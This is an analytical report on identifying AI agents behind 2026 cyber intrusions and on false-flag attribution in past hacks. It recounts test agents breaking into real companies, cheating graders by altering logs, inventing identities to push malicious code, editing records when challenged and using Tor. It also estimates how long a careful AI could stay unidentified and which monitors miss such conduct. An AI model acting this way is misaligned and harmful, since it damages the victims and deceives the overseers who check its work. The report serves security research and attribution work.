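### Two investigations of the Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face knew from the start that its attacker was an AI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an autonomous agent that had carried out the entire intrusion, with many thousands of actions spread over short-lived machines. The agent's harness seemed to have been designed for security research. But Hugging Face did not know which model the agent ran on, or whether it was a commercial model tricked into ignoring its safeguards or an open-weight model that had none. The company named no suspect and reported the case to the police.

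The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, later listed the signs that had pointed to AI, which Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* summarises. The attacker repeated actions that had already worked, followed brilliant moves with pointless commands, pursued many approaches at once, produced thousands of lines of invented log text and left encryption keys exposed. These signs are plausible, but the Alliance drew up the list already knowing that the attacker was an AI, and nobody has measured how often human intruders leave similar traces. Help Net Security expects the signs to change as models improve.

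At OpenAI, the investigation began with a different problem. The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August gives the sequence:

| Date in July | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | The agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intruder has reached OpenAI's data |
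| 19 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI flags unusual activity, which staff trace to agents in a cybersecurity test |
| 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacts Hugging Face again |
| 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

The files were in an account on an outside storage platform, where the agents had been keeping stolen material and attack code. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials in the files while responding to the intrusion into its own systems. It also told OpenAI that its investigators had found the same storage account and the hostname, or network name, of the server from which OpenAI's test machines fetched software packages.

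The credentials alone left some doubt. The agents had found some Hugging Face credentials on public web pages, where another attacker could also have found them, and OpenAI concluded from the match only that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. A shared storage account is less likely to be a coincidence. The hostname points directly to OpenAI, and an unrelated intruder would have little reason to leave it in Hugging Face's systems.

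Hugging Face may already have had this hostname when it published its disclosure. But an investigator can learn little from the name of another company's internal server without recognising it, and OpenAI could recognise this one immediately.

OpenAI made the connection partly by luck. The alert of 19 July came from the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company says that attack contributed nothing to the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, they would not have triggered the alert, and OpenAI would have made the connection only if someone there had read about the intrusion and suspected the company's own tests.

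Earlier alerts had not led to that suspicion. On 27 June staff traced a scan of the research network to agents in the same test, saw that they were exchanging messages through the package server, and decided there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July staff found that agents had gained administrator control of that server. Staff took it offline, and the tests resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

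OpenAI paid outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its main findings. For a separate, unpaid review, METR (2026), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sent three people to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They focused on the period from 7 to 13 July and left out the earlier incidents in training. There is therefore good independent evidence that OpenAI was responsible for the break-in, but for May the public has to rely on OpenAI's statements and on what volunteers can find.

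### The probing of 13 May

OpenAI's August report had mentioned an earlier incident, on 13 May, in which an agent used a Hugging Face user's exposed key to look for a file from a protein database. In September Wiedermann-Möller, one of those volunteers, discovered that the activity had gone further. According to *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, agents had taken over two user accounts and sent unusually formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. The researchers who reviewed the evidence thought this looked like an attempt to map the network or test it for weaknesses, although they saw no sign that the agents had got in.

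Tom Hegel of the security company SentinelOne said that the activity matched the agents' known behaviour "to a tee", and Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale agreed. Like the RubyGems attribution, their judgement is based on a comparison with cases OpenAI had already confirmed. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the event of 13 May and had now told Hugging Face about the activity Wiedermann-Möller had flagged. It did not dispute that the agents were its own. It is unclear whether OpenAI knew about the probing when it wrote the August report.

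At the Black Hat security conference in August, OpenAI staff said they were using AI to search more than 7 billion logs (SC Media, 2026). An investigator who does not know what to look for can easily miss two hijacked accounts in that much data.

Each victim could see only a small part of the agents' activity. On 11 May, agents posted test edits on a public wiki and began to flood RubyGems. On 12 May, one of them left the first message on the improvised board inside OpenAI, and on 13 May others were probing Hugging Face. Someone with all four sets of records might have suspected a common source within days. But RubyGems saw junk packages, the wiki's moderators saw spam, and only OpenAI could connect these events with its agents' behaviour.

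### Attempts to remove traces

OpenAI found that its agents had sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs so that the automated grader would not notice they had cheated. They wrote openly about this in their reasoning. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see, and it found little evidence that the agents had tried to deceive human reviewers.

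Outside OpenAI, the agents' efforts to hide were inconsistent. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists cleanup among the roughly 1,100 actions of the last day, and Hugging Face had to separate real damage from decoy activity. On the wiki, agents discussed ways to evade detection and Tor, a network that conceals a user's address, but they did so on public pages and made backups when the moderator deleted them. Some of the RubyGems scripts deleted their working files after each upload. Edwards thought a related technique limited the forensic traces, but programmers often delete temporary files, and the results stayed on a public registry under the agents' accounts.

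The agents mostly hid from whatever could interfere with their task, such as a grader or a moderator. They showed little concern about the possibility of an investigation months later, so these incidents are weak evidence of how well an agent could hide from investigators if it made that a priority.

Some of the exposure was also hard to avoid. Agents that start separately and have no agreed channel must leave messages where other agents they have had no contact with can find them, and researchers can find them there too. A group with a private channel from the start would not need to leave its messages in the open.

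### If one of the links had been missing

Identifying the agents depended on traces they carelessly left, methods they repeated, the work of outside researchers, and the developer's confirmation of the researchers' findings. The importance of each factor varied by case.

| If this had been missing | RubyGems | German wiki | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless traces | The shared files and methods would still point to the wiki | Speed and content would still suggest agents, but less would suggest OpenAI | The two companies would have had no stolen credentials or storage account to compare |
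| Repeated methods | Only AI-written code and an easily forged name would remain | Little would change | The July case would stand, but the probing in May would be hard to attribute |
| Outside researchers | The case would probably still be unsolved | OpenAI would know, but the public might not | The July case would stand, but the full extent of the May activity might be unknown |
| OpenAI's confirmation | The link to the wiki would remain, but not a firm link to OpenAI | An educated guess would remain | Investigators would have to trace the hostname or the storage account themselves |

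OpenAI's confirmation was the hardest evidence to replace, and it sometimes came late. Two people told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face break-in. Four people said that efforts to widen the internal investigation had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denies that its lawyers discouraged an investigation. It acknowledged its role in both the wiki and RubyGems cases only after Nightingale had published evidence that would have been awkward to contradict.

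The outside researchers were limited to public sites, such as wikis, package registries and text-sharing sites. If agents had broken into a private company's server and left nothing on the open web, Nightingale would have had nothing to find. The company's investigators might have looked for a human intruder, as Edwards did, and OpenAI would have had no particular reason to search its logs for that company's name.

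The RubyGems attack was the earliest known incident involving OpenAI's agents but the seventh to become public, according to a Wall Street Journal count cited in Punto Informatico's *Agenti di OpenAI hanno attaccato RubyGems a maggio*. This order suggests that there may be more cases, and many of the security experts mentioned in the article expected further discoveries.

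## How long an AI-run campaign could stay unattributed

Security companies noticed the flood of packages on RubyGems within a week of the first upload, but another four months passed before the public learned whose agents had sent them. How long it takes to detect an intrusion depends mostly on how well the victim monitors its systems. How long it then takes to identify the attacker depends mostly on who holds the evidence, and how long it takes to name the attacker publicly depends mostly on whether those who know want to share the answer.

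### Delays when people run the attack

The first interval, dwell time, has the best statistics. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for the intrusions the company investigated in 2025, up from 11 days the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who got remote IT jobs under false pretences. Dwell time averaged 393 days in cases involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives spies hidden access through devices that ordinary security software cannot monitor.

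The overall median is probably too short a baseline for an AI that wants to stay hidden, because it includes attackers who reveal themselves. Attackers told the victim about the intrusion in 14% of Mandiant's cases, and in 44% of ransomware cases, where they must contact the victim to demand a ransom. CSO Online's *Faster attacks and ‘recovery denial’ ransomware reshape threat landscape* (2026) adds that the median was 9 days when victims discovered the intrusion themselves and 25 when outsiders told them. A hidden AI would behave more like a spy than an extortionist, so 122 days is the better comparison, although that figure also covers only intrusions that somebody eventually found.

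The longer an intrusion goes undiscovered, the harder it also becomes to identify the intruder. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) warns that companies commonly keep their logs for only 90 days. If such a company discovers an intrusion after 122 days, it has lost the first month of logs, including the evidence of how the intruder got in.

Two cases illustrate the later intervals. The attack on Sony became obvious in late November 2014, and the American government blamed North Korea less than four weeks later. NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world on 27 June 2017, was also obvious, but Britain and the United States did not publicly blame the Russian military until 15 February 2018, more than seven months later.

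In the SolarWinds case, detection took longest. Intruders hid a backdoor in updates to a widely used network management program, which customers began to receive in March 2020. The security company FireEye exposed the campaign in December. On 5 January 2021 American agencies called it "likely Russian in origin". The White House definitively named Russia's foreign intelligence service on 15 April, 100 days later and about 13 months after the first compromised updates. Governments rarely publish when they became confident, so outsiders cannot tell how much of such a delay was spent investigating and how much was spent deciding whether to speak.

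### Tests that reached real companies

In several AI-run intrusions of 2026, the AI's developer found out before the victim did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three of them. The company's Claude models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment, built by the company Irregular, connected to the internet.

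Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and got into one of the company's databases. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, Python's main public package registry. The package ran on 15 computers, including a security company's malware scanner, and the model used credentials from that scanner to get further into the company's systems.

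The earliest of these intrusions was in April. Anthropic started searching its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in, and had found all three incidents by the next day. It notified the victims on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two victims it had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions.

PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package after about an hour. But nothing in the package identified whose model had uploaded it, and Anthropic discovered the connection with Claude only when it read its own transcripts.

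The July search covered 141,006 test runs but missed others. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic came across the missing transcripts and found a fourth intrusion, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. The company had held a record of the attack for about seven months without knowing it. Its 9 September report (Anthropic, 2026) describes a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million for review by Claude, which found no other cases as serious. This is somewhat reassuring about Anthropic's models, but the company was using its own model to check itself, and METR had not yet carried out its independent investigation.

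Better monitoring could shorten the delay considerably. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the incidents, those that can block an action as it happens reliably caught the behaviour. Other monitors, which review a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. A developer can therefore misread an incident even with a complete record of it.

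Google's case began in May, also in a test by Irregular. According to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026), the Gemini model got into three websites that it mistakenly treated as part of the exercise. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* explains that one belonged to a company with the same name as the fictional target. The model guessed a password there. For the other two, it found credentials in public online repositories.

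*Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (Senjo M R, 2026) reports that Irregular alerted Google to the intrusions in late July, but the public learned of them only in mid-September, after the Wall Street Journal had made inquiries. Google says it had notified the authorities. At least seven weeks passed between identification and publication, compared with six days for Anthropic's first three cases. Difficulty in tracing the intrusions cannot explain the difference, because both companies knew whose model was responsible as soon as they learned of them.

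### Ten cases with dates

In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test. The model submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub and invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, as Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The attack failed. The institute reported the incident on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

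In the other case, people directed the AI. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an attacker who built a group of agents around a coding chatbot. The agents stole thousands of credentials in under six hours, fixing errors and changing their internet addresses without help. Mandiant traced the campaign to a "suspected financially motivated" actor, whom it did not name.

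| Case | Began | First noticed | Responsible party made public | Who made the link, and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Unclear | Mid-September 2025 | November 2025 | Anthropic, from its usage records and other evidence |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 in a test | January 2026 | August | 9 September (about 8 months) | Anthropic, from test transcripts |
| Three other Claude tests | From April | 24 July, except the PyPI package | 30 July (up to 4 months) | Anthropic, from test transcripts |
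| RubyGems | 5 May | By 11 May | 11 September (about 4 months) | Outside researchers, from shared files and methods; OpenAI confirmed |
| German wiki | By 2 June | 2 June | 4 September (at least 3 months) | Outside researchers, from posts and server logs; OpenAI confirmed |
| The attacker in Zhuhai | By 7 May | Unclear | 30 July (at least 12 weeks) | Unit 42, from the attacker's exposed files |
| Gemini in a test | May | By late July | 18 September (about 4 months) | Irregular, which ran the test; Google confirmed |
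| Hugging Face | 11 July | By 16 July | 21 July (10 days) | OpenAI and Hugging Face, by comparing their findings |
| Mythos 5 in a British government test | July | By 4 August | 4 August (up to 5 weeks) | The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the test |
| Theft of credentials by agents | Unclear | Unclear | Still unnamed on 8 September | Mandiant, only as far as a likely motive |

Attribution was quick in the Hugging Face case because the victim recognised a serious attack within days and the developer had its own alert to follow up. In the January case, nothing prompted anyone to investigate.

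Between these extremes, victims often saw something but did not consider it worth a long investigation. A victim who dismisses an event as junk may never try to identify who was behind it. The wiki's moderator removed the agents' posts as spam. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes a smaller incident, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide during a test on 18 July, and the department flagged it as spam. Nothing in the article suggests that the police knew an AI had written the tip before Anthropic told them months later.

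### Why the known cases may mislead

The table can include only discovered cases, which biases it towards short delays. Suppose that AI agents had carried out ten intrusions a month since January 2026, and that half took three months to discover and half took fifteen. An observer in October 2026 would know only about intrusions with a three-month delay and might conclude that three months was typical, when the true average would be nine. Since most of the known AI-run intrusions happened in 2026, the data cannot yet include a delay of several years.

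Most of the agents also did not try to stay hidden for long. Anthropic says that Claude never tried to conceal evidence in its four cases. METR and Redwood Research found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face often tried to cover their tracks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*. Those agents still left enough evidence for the two companies to identify them within days. The British test showed that a model can pose as several people, but that model invented the identities to get its code accepted, not to mislead a later investigation.

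The most important limitation is that somebody with privileged records usually helped. In eight of the ten cases, the decisive evidence or the final confirmation came from the model's developer or the organisation testing it. Neither source would exist if someone ran an open-weight model privately. The other two cases are closer to that situation. Unit 42 found the attacker in Zhuhai because of an exposed folder, but nobody has publicly named the credential thieves. Two cases are far too few to show how long an operator would usually stay unidentified if no developer helped investigators.

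Defenders can detect even capable agents quickly. In October 2026, agents belonging to a start-up called Cathedral found a way into Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off the agents' access the same day. But the case doesn't show how long Anthropic would have taken to identify the attacker, because Cathedral came forward itself as part of a programme that rewards people for reporting security flaws.

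### One mistake in a hundred intrusions

A campaign with many targets gives investigators many chances. Suppose that each intrusion has a 2% chance of exposing the operator, for example through a server rented in the operator's name, and that these chances are independent. The probability that at least one of 100 intrusions exposes the operator is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

The chance passes 50% at the 35th intrusion. An agent that broke into ten systems a week would reach that point in its fourth week, although investigators would still need time to find the mistake and follow it up. The 2% is an invented figure, and the result depends heavily on it:

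| Chance of exposure per intrusion | 10 intrusions | 100 intrusions | 1,000 intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 87% | Practically 100% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

A twentyfold reduction in the error rate would therefore protect a campaign of 100 intrusions quite well, but not one of 1,000.

Exposing the operator of one intrusion helps attribute others only if investigators can link them to it. If each intrusion has a 2% chance of exposing the operator, two in 100 would do so on average. Without such links, the other 98 victims would still not know who attacked them. If investigators could link 80% of those 98 to the exposed ones, they could attribute about 80 intrusions in total. The links have to be fairly specific, such as a shared server or the 49 files that connected RubyGems with the German wiki.

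Links also become harder to find over time. If each intrusion has a 0.1% chance of exposure and there are ten a week, the probability of at least one exposure reaches 50% in the 70th week. By then, victims that keep logs for 90 days would have records of only about the last 130 of almost 700 intrusions. Investigators might still reconstruct the earlier ones if they found the agent's own logs or a provider's records.

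The 87% figure assumes that errors in different intrusions are independent, but an agent may repeat the same setup every time, so that one error affects every intrusion. If the 2% were entirely the chance of such a shared error, the probability of exposure would still be 2% after 100 intrusions. If the error did occur, though, investigators would have 100 chances to find it and probably a way to link the whole campaign. Real campaigns are likely to involve both shared and independent errors, so the true probability for 100 intrusions would lie between 2% and 87%.

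In the summer of 2026, one exposure also led to others that had no forensic connection to it. OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its records, where it found four more intrusions. The Hugging Face break-in also prompted the web searches that uncovered the wiki and RubyGems cases. Irregular's warning to Google came in the same period. People who learn that a kind of attack is possible start looking for it, so even an operator whose intrusions share no servers or files may lose its anonymity through someone else's mistake.

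### From ten days to more than a year

When agents made little effort to hide from investigators and their developers held records, the documented delays ranged from ten days to about eight months, with several around three or four months. These delays should be counted from the start of the intrusion, because an agent can do a great deal before anyone notices. The four Claude incidents took only 10 to 34 hours of active work per run, and the theft of credentials took less than six hours. Even Mandiant's 14-day median is long enough for either.

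Human espionage is the only available guide to how long a careful AI running on private hardware could stay unattributed. If detection takes 122 days, and identification and publication take another four months, as they did after the discovery of SolarWinds, the total is about eight months. If detection instead takes 393 days, the average for BRICKSTORM, the total is about 17 months. These totals combine figures from different kinds of cases, and no AI-run campaign has yet confirmed them. They are also most plausible for a small number of intrusions. An AI that needed hundreds would have a good chance of staying unidentified that long only if it made mistakes that expose it much less often than once in 50 attempts, or prevented investigators from linking its intrusions.

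## False flags and the framing of other actors

People may suspect an innocent party of an attack that nobody has formally attributed. Investigators can make this mistake even when the attacker hasn't misled them, as when Edwards took the RubyGems scripts for the work of an experienced programmer. In a false flag operation, the attacker plants evidence so that investigators will blame someone else, whereas an attacker who merely hides tries to keep them from identifying anyone.

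*Walking in your enemy's shadow* (Guerrero-Saade and Raiu, 2017), by two researchers at the Russian security company Kaspersky, similarly distinguishes attacks that are hard to attribute from attacks with clear traits that point to the wrong party. Framing someone takes more work than hiding, because investigators have to find the planted clue, recognise whose habit it imitates and believe it. If they do, they may stop looking for the real attacker.

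A false flag can be useful even when nobody fully believes it. Kaspersky's *Wave your false flags!* warns that attackers manipulate clues partly to waste investigators' limited time. The Cipher Brief argues that the aim is often to weaken public confidence in attribution, and with it the political will to respond, rather than to fool intelligence services.

### Olympic Destroyer and the forged header

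On 9 February 2018, shortly before the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, a self-spreading program began wiping files on computers connected with the Games. Kaspersky's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* reports that display monitors and Wi-Fi failed, visitors could not print their tickets, and a nearby resort lost control of its ski gates and lifts.

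Within days, security companies had found links to several possible culprits. Cisco Talos pointed out similarities with NotPetya. The Israeli company Intezer reported that 18.5% of the code matched a password-stealing tool used by APT3, a Chinese group. That tool was based on Mimikatz, a program anyone can download, so the match meant little. Other features, such as wiping only the beginning of large files, resembled the malware from the Bangladesh bank theft, which suggested the North Korean group Lazarus. But researchers had already published a description of the wiping routine, so anybody could have copied it.

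The strongest clue also pointed to Lazarus. Most programs built with Microsoft's standard tools contain a "Rich header", a hidden list of the tools that produced them. On 13 February Kaspersky found that the header in the file-wiping component was identical to one in earlier Lazarus malware and matched no other file the company knew.

Kaspersky's analysts were suspicious because the rest of the evidence was a poor match for Lazarus. Lazarus protected parts of its malware with passwords of 30 or more characters that it never stored in the program, whereas Olympic Destroyer's password was "123" and was stored in the program. North Korea also had no obvious reason to sabotage a ceremony that Kim Jong-un's sister was attending.

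Kaspersky's analysts compared the wiper's header with the program it was supposed to describe. The header listed tools from Visual Studio 6, an old Microsoft programming package, but the program contained start-up code that only the 2010 version produces. Somebody had copied the header from a Lazarus file. A second version of the wiper, apparently compiled less than two hours after the attack on the hotels began, had a genuine header. The attackers had removed a built-in 60-minute delay from this version, and Kaspersky thinks they were in a hurry and forgot to add the forged header.

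This is unusually good evidence because anyone with the file can repeat the comparison. According to Malpedia, a catalogue of malware, Cisco Talos published its doubts about all the suspects on 26 February, 17 days after the attack, and Kaspersky published its proof of the forgery on 8 March, 27 days after the attack.

Exposing the forgery largely cleared Lazarus but did not identify the forger. Cisco Talos concluded that the available evidence was contradictory. Kaspersky noticed methods that the Russian group Sofacy (also called APT28) had used before, but said that someone might be framing Sofacy too.

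Other investigators got further by using different evidence. Slashdot's *How the 2018 Olympic Cyberattack Was Traced To Russian Hackers*, which summarises a Wired article, credits Michael Matonis of the security company FireEye. He concentrated on malicious documents associated with the attack rather than on the worm, and realised that a single free tool had produced them. The trail eventually led to a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, an entry in an online guide to cyber law, records that Britain publicly blamed Russia on 19 October 2020, 32 months after the attack, and that American prosecutors charged six GRU officers.

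American intelligence may have known much sooner. A couple of weeks after the first conflicting reports, the Washington Post cited two anonymous officials who said Russian military spies were responsible. Kaspersky complained at the time that such articles contained nothing anyone could verify. The complaint was fair, but the officials appear to have been right. If so, the forgery confused people who had only the malware to study, but not those with better sources.

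### The caliphate that took over a French broadcaster

The intruders who attacked TV5Monde on 8 April 2015 used a cruder disguise, calling themselves the CyberCaliphate. They took the network off the air, hijacked its website and Facebook page, and posted what they claimed were identity cards and CVs of French soldiers involved in operations against Islamic State. Graham Cluley's *TV5Monde attack proves hacking attribution is very difficult* recalls that BBC News attributed the attack to "Islamic State hackers" and calls this a reasonable supposition at the time.

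The disguise lasted about two months. In June The Moscow Times (2015) reported that the website where the "Cyber Caliphate" had published information about the attack shared a block of internet addresses and a domain name server with APT28. French investigators also believed that someone had typed the code on a Cyrillic keyboard during office hours in Moscow and St Petersburg, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russia Pegged for ‘Cyber Caliphate’ Attack on TV5Monde*. An attacker could fake the keyboard and the hours fairly easily. The shared hosting seems to be stronger evidence, though unrelated customers can have neighbouring addresses. The Paris prosecutor's office was by then "focusing on the Russian angle" (The Washington Times, 2015).

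Finding Russian spies in TV5 Monde's network did not prove that they had stopped its broadcasts. The Social Media Monthly's *TV5 Monde, Russia and the CyberCaliphate* lists three possible explanations that the security company Trend Micro considered: two unrelated groups were in the network, the Russian group APT28 passed information to Islamist hackers, or APT28 staged the whole thing. Trend Micro thought the second highly unlikely because APT28 had itself targeted Islamic extremists. The third was also doubtful, since such a public attack would have been out of character for APT28.

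Ten years after the attack on TV5 Monde, France officially blamed the GRU in the French Foreign Ministry's *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* (29 April 2025). According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of TV5 Monde*, it is unknown why Russia would have posed as Islamic State. The broadcaster's chief executive said in 2015 that he did not have "the slightest idea" why Russians would attack his network. The false explanation was probably easier to believe because Islamic State had an obvious motive, unlike Russia.

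### Turla on Iranian servers

The third case may not be a false flag, though it is often described as one. In November 2017 and January 2018 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned about two programs, Neuron and Nautilus, that a suspected Russian group called Turla was using to spy on its victims. In October 2019 the NCSC's *Advisory* (2019), produced with the American National Security Agency, added that the programs were very likely Iranian and that their owners almost certainly had not known Turla was using them.

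Turla broke into the systems an Iranian group used to run its operations. It copied lists of victims, passwords and the code needed to build the group's programs. It tested the programs on computers it already controlled, then used them on new victims. It also took over backdoors the Iranians had installed.

The order of events helped to expose this. On some computers, someone using an address associated with Iranian groups had installed a program, and Turla's servers had connected to it later. Turla had also scanned more than 3,500 addresses for Iranian backdoors, which the group that installed them should not have needed to do. Dark Reading's *Russian Hackers Using Iranian APT's Infrastructure in Widespread Attacks* reports that Symantec, another security company, had already described one such intrusion in June 2019, and that this was thought to be the first publicly known case of one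 state's hackers taking over another's attack infrastructure.

RFE/RL reported that Turla had been "pretending to be Iranian" and that victims would have seen the attacks as Iranian. Victims could plausibly have drawn that conclusion, but the advisory doesn't mention Turla planting evidence to incriminate Iran. It says the group used the tools to serve its own intelligence requirements. Turla may have welcomed the misleading traces as a side effect, or may not have cared about them.

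This situation is in one respect worse for an investigator than Olympic Destroyer, because the stolen programs really were Iranian and so contained no mismatch. Only the connections showed that someone else was using them.

| Case | Whom the first evidence suggested | What corrected it | Time to a public correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympic Destroyer | North Korea, China or Russia, depending on the analyst | A header that did not match the program | 17 to 27 days |
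| TV5Monde | Supporters of Islamic State | Hosting shared with APT28 | About two months |
| Turla | Turla, according to the NCSC; Iran, as victims would have seen it | The order of connections and the search for backdoors | 19 to 23 months after the first British warning |

### Borrowed tools, used badly

Guerrero-Saade and Raiu described this kind of theft two years before the Turla advisory. In what they call fourth-party collection, one intelligence service spies on another's hacking operations. The spying service may obtain the other's programs, servers and procedures as well as the stolen information. It could then produce evidence that an investigator with only technical data might be unable to recognise as misleading.

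Some of their cases show why imitation is hard to sustain, though they do not claim that it usually fails. A group they call Dancing Salome used spyware from HackingTeam, an Italian company that sold surveillance software to governments and whose code had leaked. Each copy of the spyware contained a customer number. The number in Dancing Salome's copies belonged to a licence for sales demonstrations, which suggested that the group had rebuilt the leaked code instead of buying the product. The group also used new servers. The shared code could have led analysts to group the attackers with HackingTeam's real customers, but the attackers did not know the product well enough to use it as those customers did.

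In another case the confusion was apparently accidental. Two groups, DarkHotel and ScarCruft, used the same hacked website within weeks of each other in 2016, and Kaspersky at first took them for one group. Its analysts later told them apart by their methods and victims. One had emailed mostly Chinese targets, while the other had concentrated on South Korea and planted its attack on websites its victims were likely to visit.

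A convincing imitator would therefore have to copy another actor's choice of victims and way of approaching them, as well as its code. It would also have to keep this up for as long as investigators were watching, which in several of these cases gave them time to find a mistake. Still, the public record includes only the false flags that somebody exposed. A perfect one would be recorded as a correct attribution, so these cases cannot show how often framing fails.

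### Copying a style and copying a group

AI could make false flags easier to carry out, since an agent would be less likely than a rushed person to forget a step. VoidLink's coding style came largely from written rules its model followed, and in principle such rules could describe another actor's style.

The experimental evidence for this is indirect. Pasquini and colleagues told agents to give a false model name but did not ask them to change their writing style, which remained recognisable.

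The 2019 study showed that deliberate changes to code can easily mislead classifiers. Framing a particular programmer is harder, because the attacker has to make the classifier pick that person, not just anyone other than the real author. Neither experiment tested whether a model could imitate a hacking group throughout a campaign, when analysts would also check the servers used and the victims targeted.

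To imitate a known group, an AI also has to know the group's habits. Security companies publish long descriptions of known groups but hold some details back. Kaspersky, for example, gave its full information on Olympic Destroyer's servers only to the police and paying customers. An agent working from public reports might reproduce the published habits very well and miss the others. An agent that broke into the group's systems, as Turla did, would have far more to copy.

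Accidental framing may be the more immediate problem. An agent trying to finish a task may use any password or backdoor it finds, including one left by a criminal group. Investigators could then blame that group, although the agent had no information about it.

### Invented people in a British test

The best evidence so far of an agent inventing identities on its own initiative comes from a test that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models attempted a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks over 122 runs. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

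In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then pressed one of them through several fake identities. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code.

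Nobody had told the agent to deceive people. An error in some task descriptions led agents to believe they could not solve the challenge within its rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs without this error. According to the institute's technical report, quoted by Willison, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people. Whether it did matters for judging its intentions, but the maintainer received the same messages either way.

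The incident shows that a current model can invent several people, use them together for a purpose and revise the record when someone becomes suspicious. The institute's account mentions no attempt to pose as a known group or plant evidence against anyone, so the incident doesn't show that the model could frame a state.

Impersonating Lazarus is also harder than inventing a person. An agent posing as Lazarus would have to match years of activity that analysts have already collected, whereas a maintainer has no earlier record to compare with an invented person's account. The maintainer was also deciding whether to accept some code, while investigators of a serious attack would be looking for signs of forgery and could spend months on it.

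The invented people did not hide the agent from the institute. The agent used the anonymity network Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, and the Tor traffic set off the alarm on 28 July. Staff stopped the tests within an hour. They had the agent's transcripts, but GitHub or the maintainer would have had much less evidence.

The agent left instructions for using its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. In a real investigation, an outsider who saw one account behave consistently might wrongly conclude that a single operator was behind it.

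### More accurate forgeries and more checks

Analysts can use AI too. After the incident, the institute combined automated scanning of its transcripts with expert review, and Anthropic and the Nightingale researchers had used models to search for agents' activity elsewhere. In these examples, AI was used to find activity, not to recognise a forgery. In the Olympic Destroyer case, Kaspersky's automated comparison produced the false match with Lazarus, and people then found the forgery by checking each feature by hand.

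Whether AI helps the forger or the analyst more depends on how accurate the imitation is and how much of it somebody checks. Suppose that a forger imitates each feature of a group correctly with the same probability, and that errors in different features are independent. The table gives the chance that analysts find no mismatch:

| Features checked | Each feature right 90% of the time | Each feature right 99% of the time |
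|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 95% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% |
| 100 | Practically 0% | 37% |

The percentages are invented, but they show how the two effects could offset each other. If AI raised a forger's accuracy on each feature from 90% to 99%, analysts who checked 20 features would usually find no mismatch. If AI also let them check 100 features, they would find one in most cases. They would then have to decide what the mismatch meant, because real groups also change their tools and make mistakes. A forger could also run the analysts' software on the forgery before using it.

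More checking of this kind would not have helped with Neuron and Nautilus, which were genuine Iranian programs. It also cannot replace evidence the forger has no chance to fake, such as an intercepted order or a hosting company's record of who paid for a server. The officials who spoke to the Washington Post about Olympic Destroyer may have had such evidence, but they didn't say what it was.

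## How governments decide whom to hold responsible

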